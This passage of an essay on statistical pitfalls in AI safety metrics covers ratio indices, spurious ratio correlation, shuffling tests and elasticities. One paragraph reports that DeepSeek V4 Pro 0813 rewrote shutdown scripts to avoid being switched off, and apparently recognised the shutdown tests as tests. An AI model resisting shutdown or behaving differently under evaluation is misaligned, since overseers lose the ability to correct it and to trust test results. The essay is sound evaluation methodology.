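Each model's scaled score then depends on which other models are in the table, so the order of two models can depend on a third that no buyer would consider. Mistral-Nemo has the lowest GPQA score of the 18 models, so its scaled capability is 0 and its S/C is undefined. If the evaluator adds a nineteenth model that scores 25% on GPQA, Mistral-Nemo's S/C becomes 6.1, above Claude-3-Haiku's 5.1. If the added model scores 20% instead, Mistral-Nemo's S/C is 2.5, below Claude-3-Haiku's 3.5.

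Adding a new top-scoring model does less damage. GPT-6 Astra would multiply every existing model's S/C by about 1.39 without changing their ranking. But a reader who compared last year's ratios with this year's would see a 39% rise, even though nobody had changed or retested the models.

### EuroSafeAI's Systemic Risk Index

The dashboard of Emmerson and colleagues, called the EuroSafeAI Systemic Risk Index, uses the formula

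score(w) = s^(1−w) × (100 − c)^w,

where s is the model's safety score out of 100, c is its score on Artificial Analysis' Intelligence Index, and w is a weight between 0 and 1 that the user sets with a slider. At w = 0 the score is the safety score alone. At w = 1 it is 100 minus the capability index, however the model behaves.

Take a model A with s = 80 and c = 60, and a model B with s = 60 and c = 30. A is ahead as long as

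80^(1−w) × 40^w > 60^(1−w) × 70^w.

Taking logarithms and collecting the terms in w gives

w < ln(80/60) / (ln(80/60) + ln(70/40)) ≈ 0.34.

A scores better than B when the weight w is below 0.34, and worse when w is above 0.34. At w = 0.5, A scores 56.6 and B scores 64.8.

The switching point depends on how Artificial Analysis builds its index. Suppose a new version with harder tests takes 20 points off every model, so that A has c = 40 and B has c = 10. The switch now comes at about 0.42. A user with the slider at 0.38 would have seen B ahead before the change and A ahead after it. Multiplying the index by a constant would also move the switching point, because the formula subtracts c from 100 before using it. The same multiplication would be harmless in S/C. If every capability score were halved, the switch would come at 0.60.

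The formula therefore treats 100 − c as a quantity with a true zero, as if a model with an index of 100 had no capability left to gain. Small differences in c change the score much more near that limit. At w = 0.5, a model that goes from c = 10 to c = 15 loses 3% of its score, and one that goes from 90 to 95 loses 29%. The Epoch Capabilities Index couldn't replace c, because GPT-5's score of 150 would make 100 − c negative.

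How the dashboard summarises safety matters just as much. Emmerson and colleagues test each item in several forms and let users choose between the average result and the worst one. Llama 3.1 8B averages 72.4 for safety, just behind Gemini 3.6 Flash at 73.7, but their worst-case scores are 35.8 and 53.3. If their capability indices were, for illustration, 10 and 50, Llama would overtake Gemini at a weight of only 0.03 on average results, but 0.40 on worst-case results.

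The slider makes the exchange rate between safety and capability visible, and users can try several weights to see whether their conclusion holds. However, although Emmerson and colleagues describe the letter grades as absolute measures, at any weight above zero a new version of the capability index could change a model's grade even if the model had not changed.

### Percentage rises in Concordia AI's Risk Index

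Percentage changes need a true zero just as ratios do, because a 50% rise means that the new value is 1.5 times the old one. Concordia AI, which published the *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026), also runs a Chinese platform that monitors the risks of the most advanced models. The platform gives each model a Risk Index in areas such as cyberattacks and biology. For the third quarter of 2025, Concordia AI reported that the highest Risk Index reached so far had risen over a year by 50% for loss of control, 38% for biological risks, 31% for cyber offence and 17% for chemical risks.

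Whether "rose 50%" is meaningful depends on how an index combines its components. A product can have a natural interpretation. Suppose C is the share of dangerous tasks a model can do, and R is the share of requests for those tasks that it complies with. If its willingness doesn't depend on the task, C × R is the share of dangerous tasks it would actually carry out. If C rises from 0.40 to 0.60 while R stays at 0.50, the product rises from 0.20 to 0.30, which is a 50% increase in the number of dangerous tasks the model would carry out.

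That reading is wrong if C is accuracy on four-option questions, because subtracting 25 points for guessing turns the same improvement into a rise of 133%. It is also wrong if the index averages C and R instead of multiplying them, which makes the rise 22%. Readers can't tell which of these is closest to the truth when a percentage is published without the formula.

Correcting for guessing makes a large difference in Concordia AI's own field. Over the same year, the best score on WMDP-Cyber, a four-option test of knowledge useful for cyberattacks, rose from 68.9 to 88.0. The increase is 28% on raw scores and 44% after subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing. Neither percentage measures how much more damage an attacker could do.

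The published percentages also describe a running maximum, which can't fall. A single unusually risky model can raise it, even if most other models have become safer. Concordia AI found that the indices of the GPT and Claude families stayed low during that year, which the four percentages don't show.

Concordia AI launched version 2.0 of its platform in July 2026, and in August its newsletter, AI Safety in China, ran the headline "risk indices rise severalfold as multiple models cross key threshold". "Rise severalfold" is a claim about ratios, so it requires an index with a true zero, and old and new models must be scored under the same version of that index. Whether a model has crossed a threshold depends only on order, so that claim holds under any change of scale that keeps the order, as long as the threshold is converted along with the scores. It doesn't show whether the threshold marks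 a real danger.

In Concordia AI's assessment of DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813, which DeepSeek commissioned, the model's dangerous capabilities were below those of the strongest models in all five areas tested, but Concordia AI stresses that this doesn't necessarily mean less risk in use. Without added guardrails, the model rewrote shutdown scripts in 40% of the relevant cases to avoid being switched off, compared with 12% with guardrails. If R is measured by those rates and C is unchanged, C/R is 3.3 times as high with guardrails as without. Since anyone can download the model and run it without guardrails, a single ratio would describe only one of the ways people use it. Concordia AI also often saw signs that the model recognised shutdown tests as tests, so both rates should be treated with caution.

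### The uplift ratio

Some ratios in AI safety divide like by like. Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose to measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. Their uplift ratio is

U = (performance of people with AI) / (performance of people without AI).

One group attempts a set of tasks with the model, and another attempts the same tasks with ordinary tools such as web search. If 10% of novices succeed without the model and 30% with it, U is 3. Both numbers are success rates on the same tasks, so the unit cancels, and U means that novices are three times as likely to succeed with the model. The researchers also recommend testing the AI alone, to find out whether people contribute anything or merely pass on its output.

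They argue that a measure without units allows comparison across tasks, whether the original score is an accuracy, a speed or a subjective quality rating. This is right for speeds, but a quality rating usually has no true zero. If judges rate plans from 1 to 5 and the average rises from 2 to 4, U is 2. If the judges had labelled the same five grades 0 to 4, the average would rise from 1 to 3 and U would be 3.

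Multiple-choice accuracy has the same weakness. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest U ≥ 5 as an example of the smallest effect that a safety study should be large enough to detect. Suppose people score 30% without the model and 50% with it on four-option questions. On the raw scores, U is 50/30 = 1.67, far below that threshold. After subtracting 25 points from each score for guessing, U is 25/5 = 5, which just meets the threshold.

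When nobody succeeds without the model, the denominator is zero and U is infinite. Vaccaro and colleagues treat this as a warning that the AI has made possible something that was impossible before, and they want such cases to get the closest scrutiny. That is sensible as an alarm, but U is infinite whether 1% or 90% of people succeed with the model. A rise from 1% to 90% is surely more alarming than a rise from 0% to 1%, yet its U is only 90.

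A high baseline causes the opposite problem. Success rates stop at 100%, so U can't exceed one divided by the baseline. If 40% of experts succeed on their own, U can be at most 2.5, even if all of them succeed with the model. No group with a baseline above 20% can reach a U of 5, so an evaluator who relied on that threshold would miss any help a model gives to skilled attackers.

The same limit applies to *Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?*, which measures how much jailbreak prompts increase the share of harmful requests that a model fulfils. The share rises from 11.8% to 70.8% for the small model Qwen2.5-0.5B and from 1.8% to 12.6% for Qwen2.5-72B. The ratios are 6.0 and 7.0, so jailbreaks seem to affect the large model more. The increases in percentage points are 59.0 and 10.8, which suggests that jailbreaks affect the small model more.

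The study compares log-odds instead. The log-odds of an event with probability p are log(p/(1 − p)), which can increase without limit. The increase is 2.90 for the small model and 2.06 for the large one. For all twelve models it lies between 1.7 and 2.9, so the effect of jailbreaks varies much less between models than it appears to in percentage points.

Log-odds would remove the ceiling from the uplift ratio too, but they are undefined when a rate is zero and unreliable when it is close to zero. If the automated judge wrongly counted 1.8% of harmless answers as harmful, those mistakes could account for the entire starting rate of the safest models in the study, leaving no true starting rate from which to measure the increase.

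## Checking for a correlation created by the division itself

Even when both scores have a true zero, dividing one by the other can create a pattern that the scores themselves don't have. Among the 18 models, S/C tends to fall as GPQA accuracy rises, with a correlation of −0.47 (−1 is a perfect straight-line fall, 0 is no straight-line relationship and +1 is a perfect straight-line rise). The safety scores themselves correlate with GPQA accuracy at +0.16, so if anything they rise slightly. An evaluator who looked only at S/C could mistake its fall for evidence that capability erodes safety.

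S/C falls as GPQA accuracy rises because GPQA accuracy is also the denominator of S/C. A high GPQA score makes a model's S/C small almost regardless of its safety. This is a ratio correlation, which appears because two compared quantities share a term through division. Statisticians have warned about it since the 1890s.

### Pearson's formula for unrelated measurements

Karl Pearson described the problem in 1897. Biologists of his time often compared bones using indices, such as a skull's breadth divided by its length, and Pearson showed that two such indices can be correlated even if the underlying measurements are not. G. Udny Yule's textbook *An Introduction to the Theory of Statistics* illustrates this with measurements of three bones, grouped in threes at random so that the measurements in each group are unrelated. If a researcher divides the first two measurements in each group by the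 third, the two ratios will probably still have a correlation of nearly +0.5, because a long third bone makes both ratios small and a short one makes both large.

Pearson's approximation predicts the size of this effect from each measurement's coefficient of variation, which is its standard deviation divided by its mean. Take three unrelated measurements X, Y and Z with coefficients of variation v_X, v_Y and v_Z. Each value can be written as the average times one plus a relative deviation:

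X = X̄(1 + x), Y = Ȳ(1 + y), Z = Z̄(1 + z).

If the deviations are small, dividing by 1 + z is almost the same as multiplying by 1 − z, so

X/Z ≈ (X̄/Z̄)(1 + x − z) and Y/Z ≈ (Ȳ/Z̄)(1 + y − z).

Both ratios now contain −z. Because x, y and z are unrelated, the covariance of x − z and y − z is just the variance of z, which is v_Z². The variances of the two expressions are v_X² + v_Z² and v_Y² + v_Z². Dividing the covariance by the two standard deviations gives the correlation:

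corr(X/Z, Y/Z) ≈ v_Z² / √((v_X² + v_Z²)(v_Y² + v_Z²)).

If all three coefficients of variation equal v, this is v²/2v² = +0.5.

An evaluator who plots S/C against C is comparing a ratio with its own denominator. The covariance of x − z and z is −v_Z², so

corr(X/Z, Z) ≈ −v_Z / √(v_X² + v_Z²).

With equal coefficients of variation, this is −1/√2, or about −0.71. Two unrelated scores can therefore produce a correlation that most readers would call strong.

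An exercise in Yule's textbook uses Pearson's skull data, in which the coefficients of variation are 3.89% for breadth, 3.50% for height and 3.24% for length. If each measurement came from a different skull chosen at random, breadth/length and height/length would still correlate at about +0.43. Finding that correlation in real skulls therefore would not show whether broad skulls tend to be high.

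### Neyman's storks

The best-known example comes from the statistician Jerzy Neyman, who gave a talk on the subject in Berkeley in 1947 and printed it in *Lectures and Conferences on Mathematical Statistics and Probability* (1952). In his story, a friend collects data from 54 counties to find out whether storks bring babies. The friend realises that large counties have more women, more babies and more storks, so he divides the numbers of storks and babies by the number of women. The data are invented, according to *Neyman's Stork data*, part of the documentation for TeachingDemos, a teaching package for statistics software.

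The counties fall into six groups of nine, and all the counties in a group have the same number of women. These are the group averages:

| Women (10,000s) | Storks | Babies | Storks per 10,000 women | Babies per 10,000 women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 15 | 3.00 | 15.00 |
| 2 | 5 | 20 | 2.50 | 10.00 |
| 3 | 6 | 25 | 2.00 | 8.33 |
| 4 | 7 | 30 | 1.75 | 7.50 |
| 5 | 8 | 35 | 1.60 | 7.00 |
| 6 | 9 | 40 | 1.50 | 6.67 |

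Within each group, the number of babies doesn't depend on the number of storks. In the smallest counties, for example, the three with 2 storks have 10, 15 and 20 babies, and so do the three with 3 storks and the three with 4. But when the friend sorts all 54 counties into classes by storks per woman, the average birth rate rises from 7.12 in the lowest class to 9.22 in the middle class and 11.67 in the highest. Across the counties, storks per woman and the birth rate correlate at +0.62.

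The last two columns of the table show where this correlation comes from. The average number of babies is 10 + 5W, where W is the number of women in ten-thousands. Dividing by W gives 5 + 10/W, which falls as W increases. Storks per woman follow a similar pattern, so both rates tend to be lower in counties with more women. Neyman proved that, under some simplifying assumptions, this happens whenever neither numerator is proportional to the denominator.

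The friend's division removed part of the effect of county size. Dividing by the number of women lowered the correlation between storks and babies from +0.83 to +0.62. Neyman's recommended method, the partial correlation, gives the right answer, which is 0. It subtracts from the numbers of storks and babies what a straight line based on the number of women would predict for each, and then correlates what is left.

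Neyman also disliked Pearson's name for the effect, "spurious correlation". He argued that the correlation between the two rates is real, but that using it to study storks and babies is a mistake. Similarly, S/C really does fall as GPQA accuracy rises across the 18 models, but it is a mistake to treat this as a finding about safety.

Two quantities can share a term without both being divided by it. Neyman pointed out that storks divided by women and babies multiplied by women would tend to correlate negatively. Similarly, the EuroSafeAI dashboard's formula includes the capability index, so a chart of its combined scores against that index would tend to slope downwards even if safety were unrelated to capability.

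In another of Neyman's examples, a scholar wanted to know whether American railway fares covered their costs. The scholar divided each railway's expenses, freight traffic and passenger traffic by its length, then used a regression, which fits the equation that best predicts one quantity from others, to estimate the cost of extra traffic. The estimates were about 7 to 8 dollars per thousand ton-miles of freight and 29 to 33 dollars per thousand passenger-miles. The scholar concluded that passenger traffic barely covered its costs.

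Neyman's colleague Evelyn Fix made up data for 189 railways in which expenses were unrelated to traffic among railways of the same length. The same regression on her per-mile figures gave about 8 and 33 dollars. The scholar's method would therefore have produced similar costs even if extra traffic had cost nothing.

### The 18 models

The same formula shows what to expect from the AgentHarm and GPQA scores. The 18 safety scores have a mean of 0.562 and a standard deviation of 0.206, so their coefficient of variation is 0.37. GPQA accuracy has a mean of 49.1% and a standard deviation of 13.9 points, which gives 0.28. If safety and capability were unrelated, Pearson's approximation would predict

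corr(S/C, C) ≈ −0.28 / √(0.37² + 0.28²) ≈ −0.61.

The actual correlation of −0.47 is weaker than this −0.61, which is a slight hint that capability is good for safety. The correlation of +0.16 between the undivided scores fits that reading. An evaluator who compared −0.47 with zero would instead think that capability was bad for safety.

Comparing the ratio with a different capability test doesn't solve the problem. Suppose an evaluator divides safety by GPQA accuracy and plots the ratio against a mathematics score that correlates with GPQA at 0.8. If safety is unrelated to both tests, the expected correlation between the ratio and the mathematics score is 0.8 × −0.61, or about −0.49. The correlation remains because the two tests measure mostly the same thing.

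Putting capability in the numerator leads to the opposite conclusion. C/R, capability per unit of risk, has a correlation of +0.40 with GPQA accuracy in the same 18 models. A company could cite this figure to claim that more capable models offer more capability for the risk, while a critic could cite the −0.47 to claim that they offer less safety for their capability. Both would be using the same 36 numbers, and neither correlation is evidence of a relationship between safety and capability.

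Dividing two safety scores by the same capability score causes Pearson's original problem. If two unrelated safety tests both had the same spread as AgentHarm scores, their ratios to GPQA accuracy would correlate at about +0.37. An evaluator could mistake this correlation for evidence that the two tests measure the same thing.

### The shuffling test

Pearson's approximation assumes small deviations, and a standard deviation equal to 37% of the mean is not small. *Statistical properties of ratios. I. Empirical results*, which used simulated samples of at least 25,000, found that the distribution of ratios departs further from a bell curve as the denominator's standard deviation grows relative to its mean. A shuffling test uses the actual scores, so it doesn't need the approximation.

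The evaluator keeps each model's GPQA score and randomly reassigns the 18 safety scores among the models. The evaluator then divides each model's new safety score by its GPQA score, correlates the 18 ratios with GPQA accuracy, and repeats the whole procedure several thousand times. Shuffling breaks any link between safety and capability, so the resulting correlations show what the division alone produces. The correlation in the original data is evidence of a link only if it is unusual among the shuffled correlations.

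The models with the lowest and highest GPQA accuracy show why shuffled ratios still fall with capability. Safety scores in the table range from 0.24 (worst) to 0.89 (best). Depending on which score it is assigned, Mistral-Nemo, which has the lowest accuracy, can have an S/C from 0.86 to 3.18, while o3-mini, which has the highest, can only have one from 0.31 to 1.15. Even with the best of the 18 safety scores, o3-mini would have a lower S/C than Mistral-Nemo would with most of them.

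| Quantities compared | Actual correlation | Average after shuffling |
|---|---|---|
| S and C | +0.16 | 0 |
| S/C and C | −0.47 | about −0.6 |
| C/R and C | +0.40 | about +0.4 |

For S/C, the shuffled correlations have a standard deviation of about 0.12, so nearly all of them are clearly negative. The actual correlation of −0.47 is unremarkable, at about one standard deviation above their average. An ordinary significance test would instead compare −0.47 with zero, and with 18 models it would just pass the usual 5% threshold.

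For C/R, the actual correlation of +0.40 is almost exactly what shuffling produces. Pearson's approximation would have predicted +0.52, because R varies even more relative to its mean than S does. An evaluator who relied on the formula might have looked for a reason why the actual correlation was so low.

Shuffling treats the 18 models as independent, which they are not. Six come from OpenAI, three from Meta and three from Mistral, and models from one developer often share data and training methods. The correlation of +0.16 between safety and capability depends heavily on Mistral, whose three models score low on both tests. Without them, the correlation is −0.19. So the table doesn't show that capability improves safety either, and 18 models are too few to reliably detect a moderate correlation, positive or negative.

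Wang and colleagues had a similar result with undivided scores. They compared AgentHarm safety with R-Judge, which tests whether a model can tell safe from unsafe records of agents' actions. Across seven models, AgentHarm safety had a rank correlation of −0.64 with the ability to recognise safe records, which looked like a tradeoff. Across 18 models, the correlation was +0.02. When the researchers drew random sets of seven from the 18, a quarter of the sets gave a correlation of at least 0.5 in either direction. Leaving the scores undivided removes the correlation created by the ratio, but chance can still produce an apparent tradeoff when there are few models.

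### When the ratio itself is the subject

Some economists and sociologists thought the warnings had gone too far. Kuh and Meyer (1955), in *Correlation and Regression Estimates when the Data are Ratios*, argued that the problem doesn't arise if the hypothesis is itself about ratios. The sociologists Glenn Firebaugh and Jack Gibbs defended ratio variables on similar grounds in 1985. For example, a criminologist who believes that people move away from towns with high crime rates should study the rate, because a resident's chance of being robbed depends on crimes per person. Dividing by population is part of the criminologist's hypothesis, whereas Neyman's friend divided by the number of women only to remove its influence.

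This defence covers some safety ratios. Suppose a company runs an agent on thousands of customer requests and wants to know whether human approval reduces unsafe actions per thousand completed tasks. The company cares about that rate because it determines how often a customer's task goes wrong. The defence also covers SafeArena's normalized safety score, which leaves out tasks the agent wasn't able to do. In both cases the denominator counts the occasions when something unsafe could have happened.

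GPQA accuracy doesn't measure exposure to harm, and a user harmed by an agent is no better off if the agent is bad at physics. If a website ranked models by S/C, it would be legitimate to report that models with high GPQA scores tend to rank low there. But that wouldn't justify claiming that these models are less safe, because that claim is about S alone.

An evaluator can check whether a conclusion is about the ratio by writing it out without the ratio. "Approval reduces unsafe actions per task" loses its meaning without "per task", so it is a claim about the rate. "More capable models are less safe" doesn't involve a ratio, so the evaluator should test it on the two scores separately.

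Even a rate that passes this check can be misread when compared with its own denominator. If one agent completes 1,000 tasks with 10 unsafe actions and another completes 2,000 with 10, the second has half the rate. This is a real difference, and a customer with one task should prefer the second agent. But the lower rate isn't evidence that the second agent does less harm in total.

Kuh and Meyer also worked out when the correlation between two ratios with a common denominator equals the partial correlation between their numerators. Under those conditions, dividing controls for the denominator, as Neyman's friend hoped it would. Franz (2007), in *Ratios*, a guide for researchers who use them, explains that this depends on whether the numerators are proportional to the denominator. Safety scores would have to double when GPQA accuracy doubles, which is a strong assumption that needs its own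 test.

### Kronmal's remedy

Almost a century after Pearson, the biostatistician Richard Kronmal complained in *Spurious Correlation and the Fallacy of the Ratio Standard Revisited* (1993) that researchers had largely ignored the warnings. He was particularly concerned about regressions with several explanatory variables, where a ratio can distort the apparent effect of a variable that isn't part of the ratio.

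For example, suppose GPQA accuracy rises from 0.30 to 0.60 over two years while the safety score stays at 0.60. S/C then falls from 2.0 to 1.0, and a regression of S/C on release date would show a steep decline. A reader might conclude that newer models are less safe, although their safety scores haven't changed.

The same thing can happen when the ratio is used to explain another variable. If more capable agents cause more incidents only because people give them more work, a low S/C will go with many incidents. The ratio would then seem to predict incidents even if the safety score did not predict them at all.

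Kronmal's remedy is to stop using the ratio as a substitute for its parts and to enter the denominator as a separate term in the regression. For the release dates, the evaluator would fit

S = a + bC + cT,

where T is the release date. The coefficient c then estimates how safety differs between older and newer models of the same capability. In the example it would be zero, as long as some models of similar capability came out at different times. If capability and release date rose in perfect step, no regression could separate them.

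With only safety and capability, the fitted line for the 18 models is

S ≈ 0.449 + 0.23C.

A 10-point increase in GPQA accuracy (C) is associated with a 0.023 increase in safety (S), with a 95% interval of about −0.05 to +0.10, so the data are compatible with a small decline, no change or a moderate rise. Dividing the fitted line by C gives S/C ≈ 0.449/C + 0.23. As GPQA accuracy rises from 30% to 70%, predicted safety rises from 0.52 to 0.61, but predicted S/C falls by about half, from 1.73 to 0.87.

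Dividing is harmless in a regression that keeps the 0.449/C term, because the regression estimates the same coefficients as the undivided one. Statisticians sometimes divide on purpose. Franz explains that this makes sense when the scatter around the line grows in proportion to the denominator, because dividing then evens out the scatter. Leaving out the 0.449/C term causes the problem, because it forces the line through zero.

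Among the 18 models, safety scores vary more at low capability than at high capability. The seven models with GPQA accuracy below 45% have safety scores from 0.24 to 0.89, while the five above 59% have scores from 0.51 to 0.77. Dividing by C would exaggerate this difference, so it is better to leave the scores undivided. Even then, the uneven scatter makes the usual error margin on the slope somewhat unreliable.

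Kronmal's remedy also assumes that the relationship is roughly linear, which could easily be false here. A very weak agent may seem safe because it can't complete a harmful task, a stronger one may complete many of them, and an even stronger one may have had better safety training. Safety would then fall and rise again as capability increases, and a fitted line could be nearly flat even though the two are related. Plotting the scores before fitting a line is an easy way to spot this.

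The remedy also requires an accurate measure of the denominator. If GPQA accuracy comes from 198 questions, luck alone typically moves a score near 50% by about 3.6 points. That is small compared with the 13.9-point spread among the 18 models, but it would matter when comparing leading models only a few points apart. In such a group, measurement error alone can produce a negative correlation between C and S/C, because a lucky GPQA result raises C and lowers S/C.

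A larger problem is that GPQA tests science knowledge, while AgentHarm requires a model to use tools over several steps, so including GPQA accuracy in the regression adjusts only for the part of capability that GPQA measures. Wang and colleagues note the same limitation in their own adjustment, which uses GPQA and MMLU. They convert all the scores to ranks, remove what the capability ranks predict, and correlate the residuals. Because they use ranks, they need the original scales only to order models consistently, not to have equal steps. They then run a version of the shuffling test with 99,999 random reassignments.

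After this adjustment, AgentHarm safety still had a rank correlation of +0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks among 19 models, so differences in knowledge, as measured by GPQA and MMLU, don't seem to explain why the two safety scores agree. The interval that accounts for many of the models sharing a developer runs from +0.17 to +0.97, so the link is probably real but its strength is very uncertain.

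## Testing whether risk grows faster than capability

Dividing a risk score by a capability score (R/C) corrects for capability only if the two scores are proportional. Proportionality also gives an exact meaning to the claim that risk grows "disproportionately". Someone who makes that claim may mean that R/C rises as models improve, or that each further unit of capability adds more risk than the last. The first can be true without the second, because if risk is a linear function of capability, R/C can rise while each unit adds the same amount of risk.

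### Intercepts and elasticities

Suppose the risk score depends on capability like this:

R = a + bC, which gives R/C = a/C + b.

R/C is constant only if the intercept, a, is zero. If a is positive, R/C falls as capability rises, as S/C did for the 18 models. With a = 0.10 and b = 0.20, increasing C from 0.2 to 0.8 raises R from 0.14 to 0.26 but lowers R/C from 0.70 to 0.33.

A negative intercept has the opposite effect. The intercept could plausibly be negative when a model needs some minimum capability to complete any harmful task. With a = −0.05 and b = 0.25, R is zero at C = 0.2. As C increases from 0.4 to 0.8, R rises from 0.05 to 0.15 and R/C rises from 0.13 to 0.19, even though each unit of capability adds the same amount of risk.

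A power law is often more convenient than a straight line:

R = kC^β, which gives log R = log k + β log C.

On a graph with logarithmic axes, where equal distances represent equal multiples, this is a straight line whose slope, β, is the elasticity. Doubling capability multiplies risk by 2^β, so risk rises by 41% if β is 0.5, doubles if β is 1 and rises 2.8-fold if β is 1.5. Since R/C = kC^(β−1), the ratio rises with capability exactly when β is greater than 1. For a power law, that is also when each further unit of capability adds more risk than the last.

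Two models are enough to calculate an elasticity:

β = ln(R₂/R₁) / ln(C₂/C₁).

The elasticity is 1.6 between the two points on the line with the negative intercept and 0.4 on the line with the positive intercept. An elasticity above 1 therefore doesn't show by itself that risk is accelerating, so evaluators should also plot the scores on ordinary axes.

Restated in terms of risk, the fitted safety line for the 18 models is R ≈ 0.551 − 0.23C. At average capability, the elasticity of risk with respect to capability is about −0.26, with a 95% interval of roughly −1.1 to +0.6. The whole interval is below 1, so the table doesn't support the claim that risk grows faster than capability. But the table compares models from different developers, and people who make this claim usually mean successive generations of models.

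### Tanner's per-weight standards

Doctors in the 1940s judged whether a heart was pumping normally by dividing its output by the patient's weight or body surface area. Tanner (1949), in *The Construction of Normal Standards for Cardiac Output in Man*, checked this practice against measurements of 50 healthy young men. On average they weighed 70.3 kg and their hearts pumped 102 ml of blood per beat, so a per-weight standard would be about 1.45 ml per kilogram. But the straight line that best fitted the measurements was

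volume per beat = 79.5 + 0.32 × weight.

In Tanner's data, a man who weighed 10% more than average pumped only about 2% more blood per beat, an elasticity of 0.22. The per-weight standard therefore sets the normal volume too high for heavy men, by about 20% at 90 kg, and too low for light ones.

| Weight | Measured volume | Normal volume, per-weight standard | Normal volume, fitted line |
|---|---|---|---|
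| 48.2 kg | 85 ml | 70 ml | 95 ml |
| 88.6 kg | 115 ml | 129 ml | 108 ml |

The light man's heart pumps 22% more than normal by the per-weight standard, but 10% less by the fitted line. The heavy man's heart pumps 11% less than normal by the per-weight standard, but 7% more by the fitted line. Franz quotes the warning in Tanner's companion paper, *Fallacy of per-weight and per-surface area standards* (1949), that many supposedly abnormal patients may have had "no more formidable a disease than statistical artefact".

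A regulator could make the same mistake with R/C. Suppose typical models follow R = 0.10 + 0.20C, and the regulator caps R/C at the ratio of the average model, which has C = 0.5 and R = 0.20. The cap is then 0.40. A model with C = 0.8 and R = 0.30 passes because its limit is 0.32, although the typical R at that capability is 0.26. A typical model with C = 0.2 has an R of 0.14 and fails because its limit is 0.08.

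The intercept can be nonzero despite the objection that a model with no capability can do no harm. For a ratio, the relationship over the range of models being compared is what matters. Franz answers a similar objection with the example of a car. Over long distances, fuel use rises in a straight line with distance, but short trips use disproportionately more fuel. The line that fits the long trips therefore doesn't pass through zero, even though a car uses no fuel at zero distance.

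Some ratios pass the test. Franz describes a study of recreational runners that predicted their speed over 5 km from their maximum oxygen uptake and body mass. The researchers let the data determine both exponents, and the best fit was

speed = 84.3 × uptake^1.01 / mass^1.03.

Both exponents are so close to 1 that dividing oxygen uptake by body mass loses almost nothing. An evaluator could fit the exponents for a safety ratio in the same way, and use the ratio only if they are near 1.

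### From brain-to-body ratios to a fitted curve

Biologists who compare the brains of different species ran into the same problem. *Multivariate Meta-Analysis of Brain-Mass Correlations in Eutherian Mammals* (Steinhausen, Zehl and colleagues, 2016) collected brain and body masses for 115 species. The brain makes up about 2% of body mass in humans, 1.9% in house mice and 3.6% in the southern flying squirrel, the highest share in the sample. Humans therefore rank about level with mice and below the squirrel on this ratio.

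The power law that fits the 115 species, with both masses in grams, is

brain mass = 0.0951 × body mass^0.688.

Because the exponent is below 1, a mammal with twice the body mass typically has a brain only 1.6 times as heavy, and the brain's share of the body falls as animals get larger. Biologists therefore divide an animal's brain mass by the mass the curve gives for its body, and call the result the encephalization quotient. For a mammal of 65 kg the curve gives about 195 g, while a human brain at 2% of that weight is 1,300 g. The human quotient is 6.68, the flying squirrel's 1.3 and the mouse's 0.53. (Whether a high quotient means high intelligence is a separate question, and Steinhausen and colleagues are cautious about it.)

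However, the fitted curve must have the right shape. Venditti, Baker and Barton (2024), in *Co-evolutionary dynamics of mammalian brain and body size*, found in data on 1,504 mammals that the relationship between brain and body mass is curved even on logarithmic axes. Brain mass rises about 44% less per unit of body mass in the largest mammals than in the smallest. A straight line on those axes therefore makes large animals' brains look too small for their bodies, which may partly explain the blue whale's low quotient of 0.19. *Macroevolutionary brain scaling is a microevolutionary metaphenomenon* (2025) reports a similar curve in birds.

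The bend also explains why biologists found different exponents when they fitted separate lines to primates, rodents and other groups. The exponents differed because the groups differ in body size. Biologists had looked for biological reasons, but Venditti and colleagues showed that one curve fits better than all the separate lines. AI developers whose models differ in capability could likewise seem to have different elasticities when their models all lie on the same curve.

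### One pair of models on three capability scales

An elasticity has no unit, but it still depends on the capability scale, as a level ratio does. Suppose a model behaves unsafely in 10% of tests and its successor in 15%, and an evaluator has three measures of their capability.

| Capability measure | Earlier model | Later model | Elasticity of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 40% | 80% | 0.6 |
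| Time horizon | 1 hour | 8 hours | 0.2 |
| Capability index | 50 | 55 | 4.3 |

In every row the numerator is ln(15/10) ≈ 0.41. Dividing it by ln 2, ln 8 and ln 1.1 gives the three results. A company could truthfully report that risk grew much more slowly than capability, and a critic that it grew four times as fast. (Plain percentages would give 50%/100% = 0.5 for accuracy going forwards and 33%/50% = 0.67 going backwards. Logarithms give 0.58 both ways.)

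The index result is the easiest to dismiss, because such an index usually has an arbitrary zero. If its publisher subtracted 40 points from every score, the two models would score 10 and 15, and the elasticity would be 1.

Accuracy and time horizon both have a true zero, but they still give different elasticities of risk with respect to capability. In this example, the horizon grows as the cube of accuracy, so when accuracy doubles, the horizon becomes 2³ = 8 times as long. The elasticity is therefore a third as large when capability is measured by horizon instead of accuracy.

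Accuracy and time horizon can diverge much further than that. Fogelson, Brown and colleagues (2026), in *Two AI Metrics Diverged*, describe a simple reason. If a model fails each step of a task with probability ε, and the steps are independent, it has an even chance of finishing a task of

n = ln 0.5 / ln(1 − ε) ≈ 0.69/ε

steps. Cutting the failure rate per step from 1% to 0.1% raises accuracy per step from 99.0% to 99.9%, which is less than 1%, but lengthens the task from 69 steps to 693. If the unsafe rate rose from 10% to 15% at the same time, its elasticity would be about 45 against accuracy and 0.18 against task length.

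Fogelson and colleagues argue that the right scale depends on what the user values. They give the example of two software engineers who use the same coding agent. One checks the agent's code at fixed intervals and wants it to be right as often as possible, so accuracy matters. The other wants to hand over the longest possible task, so the time horizon matters. A claim about disproportionate risk should therefore include the scale, as in "the unsafe rate grew more slowly than the time horizon", and a reason for choosing it.

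### Expected harm and the rate of incidents

The risk score, R, also has a scale problem because it can't exceed 1. If R starts at 0.10 and grows with an elasticity of 1.5 relative to capability, it reaches 1 once capability has risen 4.6-fold. After that, R can't rise even if the models become more dangerous.

Harm has no such ceiling. A rough formula for it is

expected harm = number of uses × rate of incidents × average harm per incident.

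R estimates only how often a system misbehaves, and only under test conditions. An agent that can make payments may misbehave less often than a chatbot and still cost its users more money, because each mistake is more expensive.

Fogelson and colleagues make this point with the formula

H = εr^t,

where ε is now the share of the time that a model misbehaves, t is time and r is the factor by which the harm of an incident grows in each period. Say that developers halve the rate every year, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, while the harm per incident triples. Expected harm per use then goes from 0.10 to 0.15 to 0.225, taking the harm of an incident in the first year as the unit. A chart of the unsafe rate would show a fourfold improvement over two years in which expected harm more than doubled. The formula is an illustration, and nobody has measured r, but the direction is plausible because more capable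 models can do more with each mistake.

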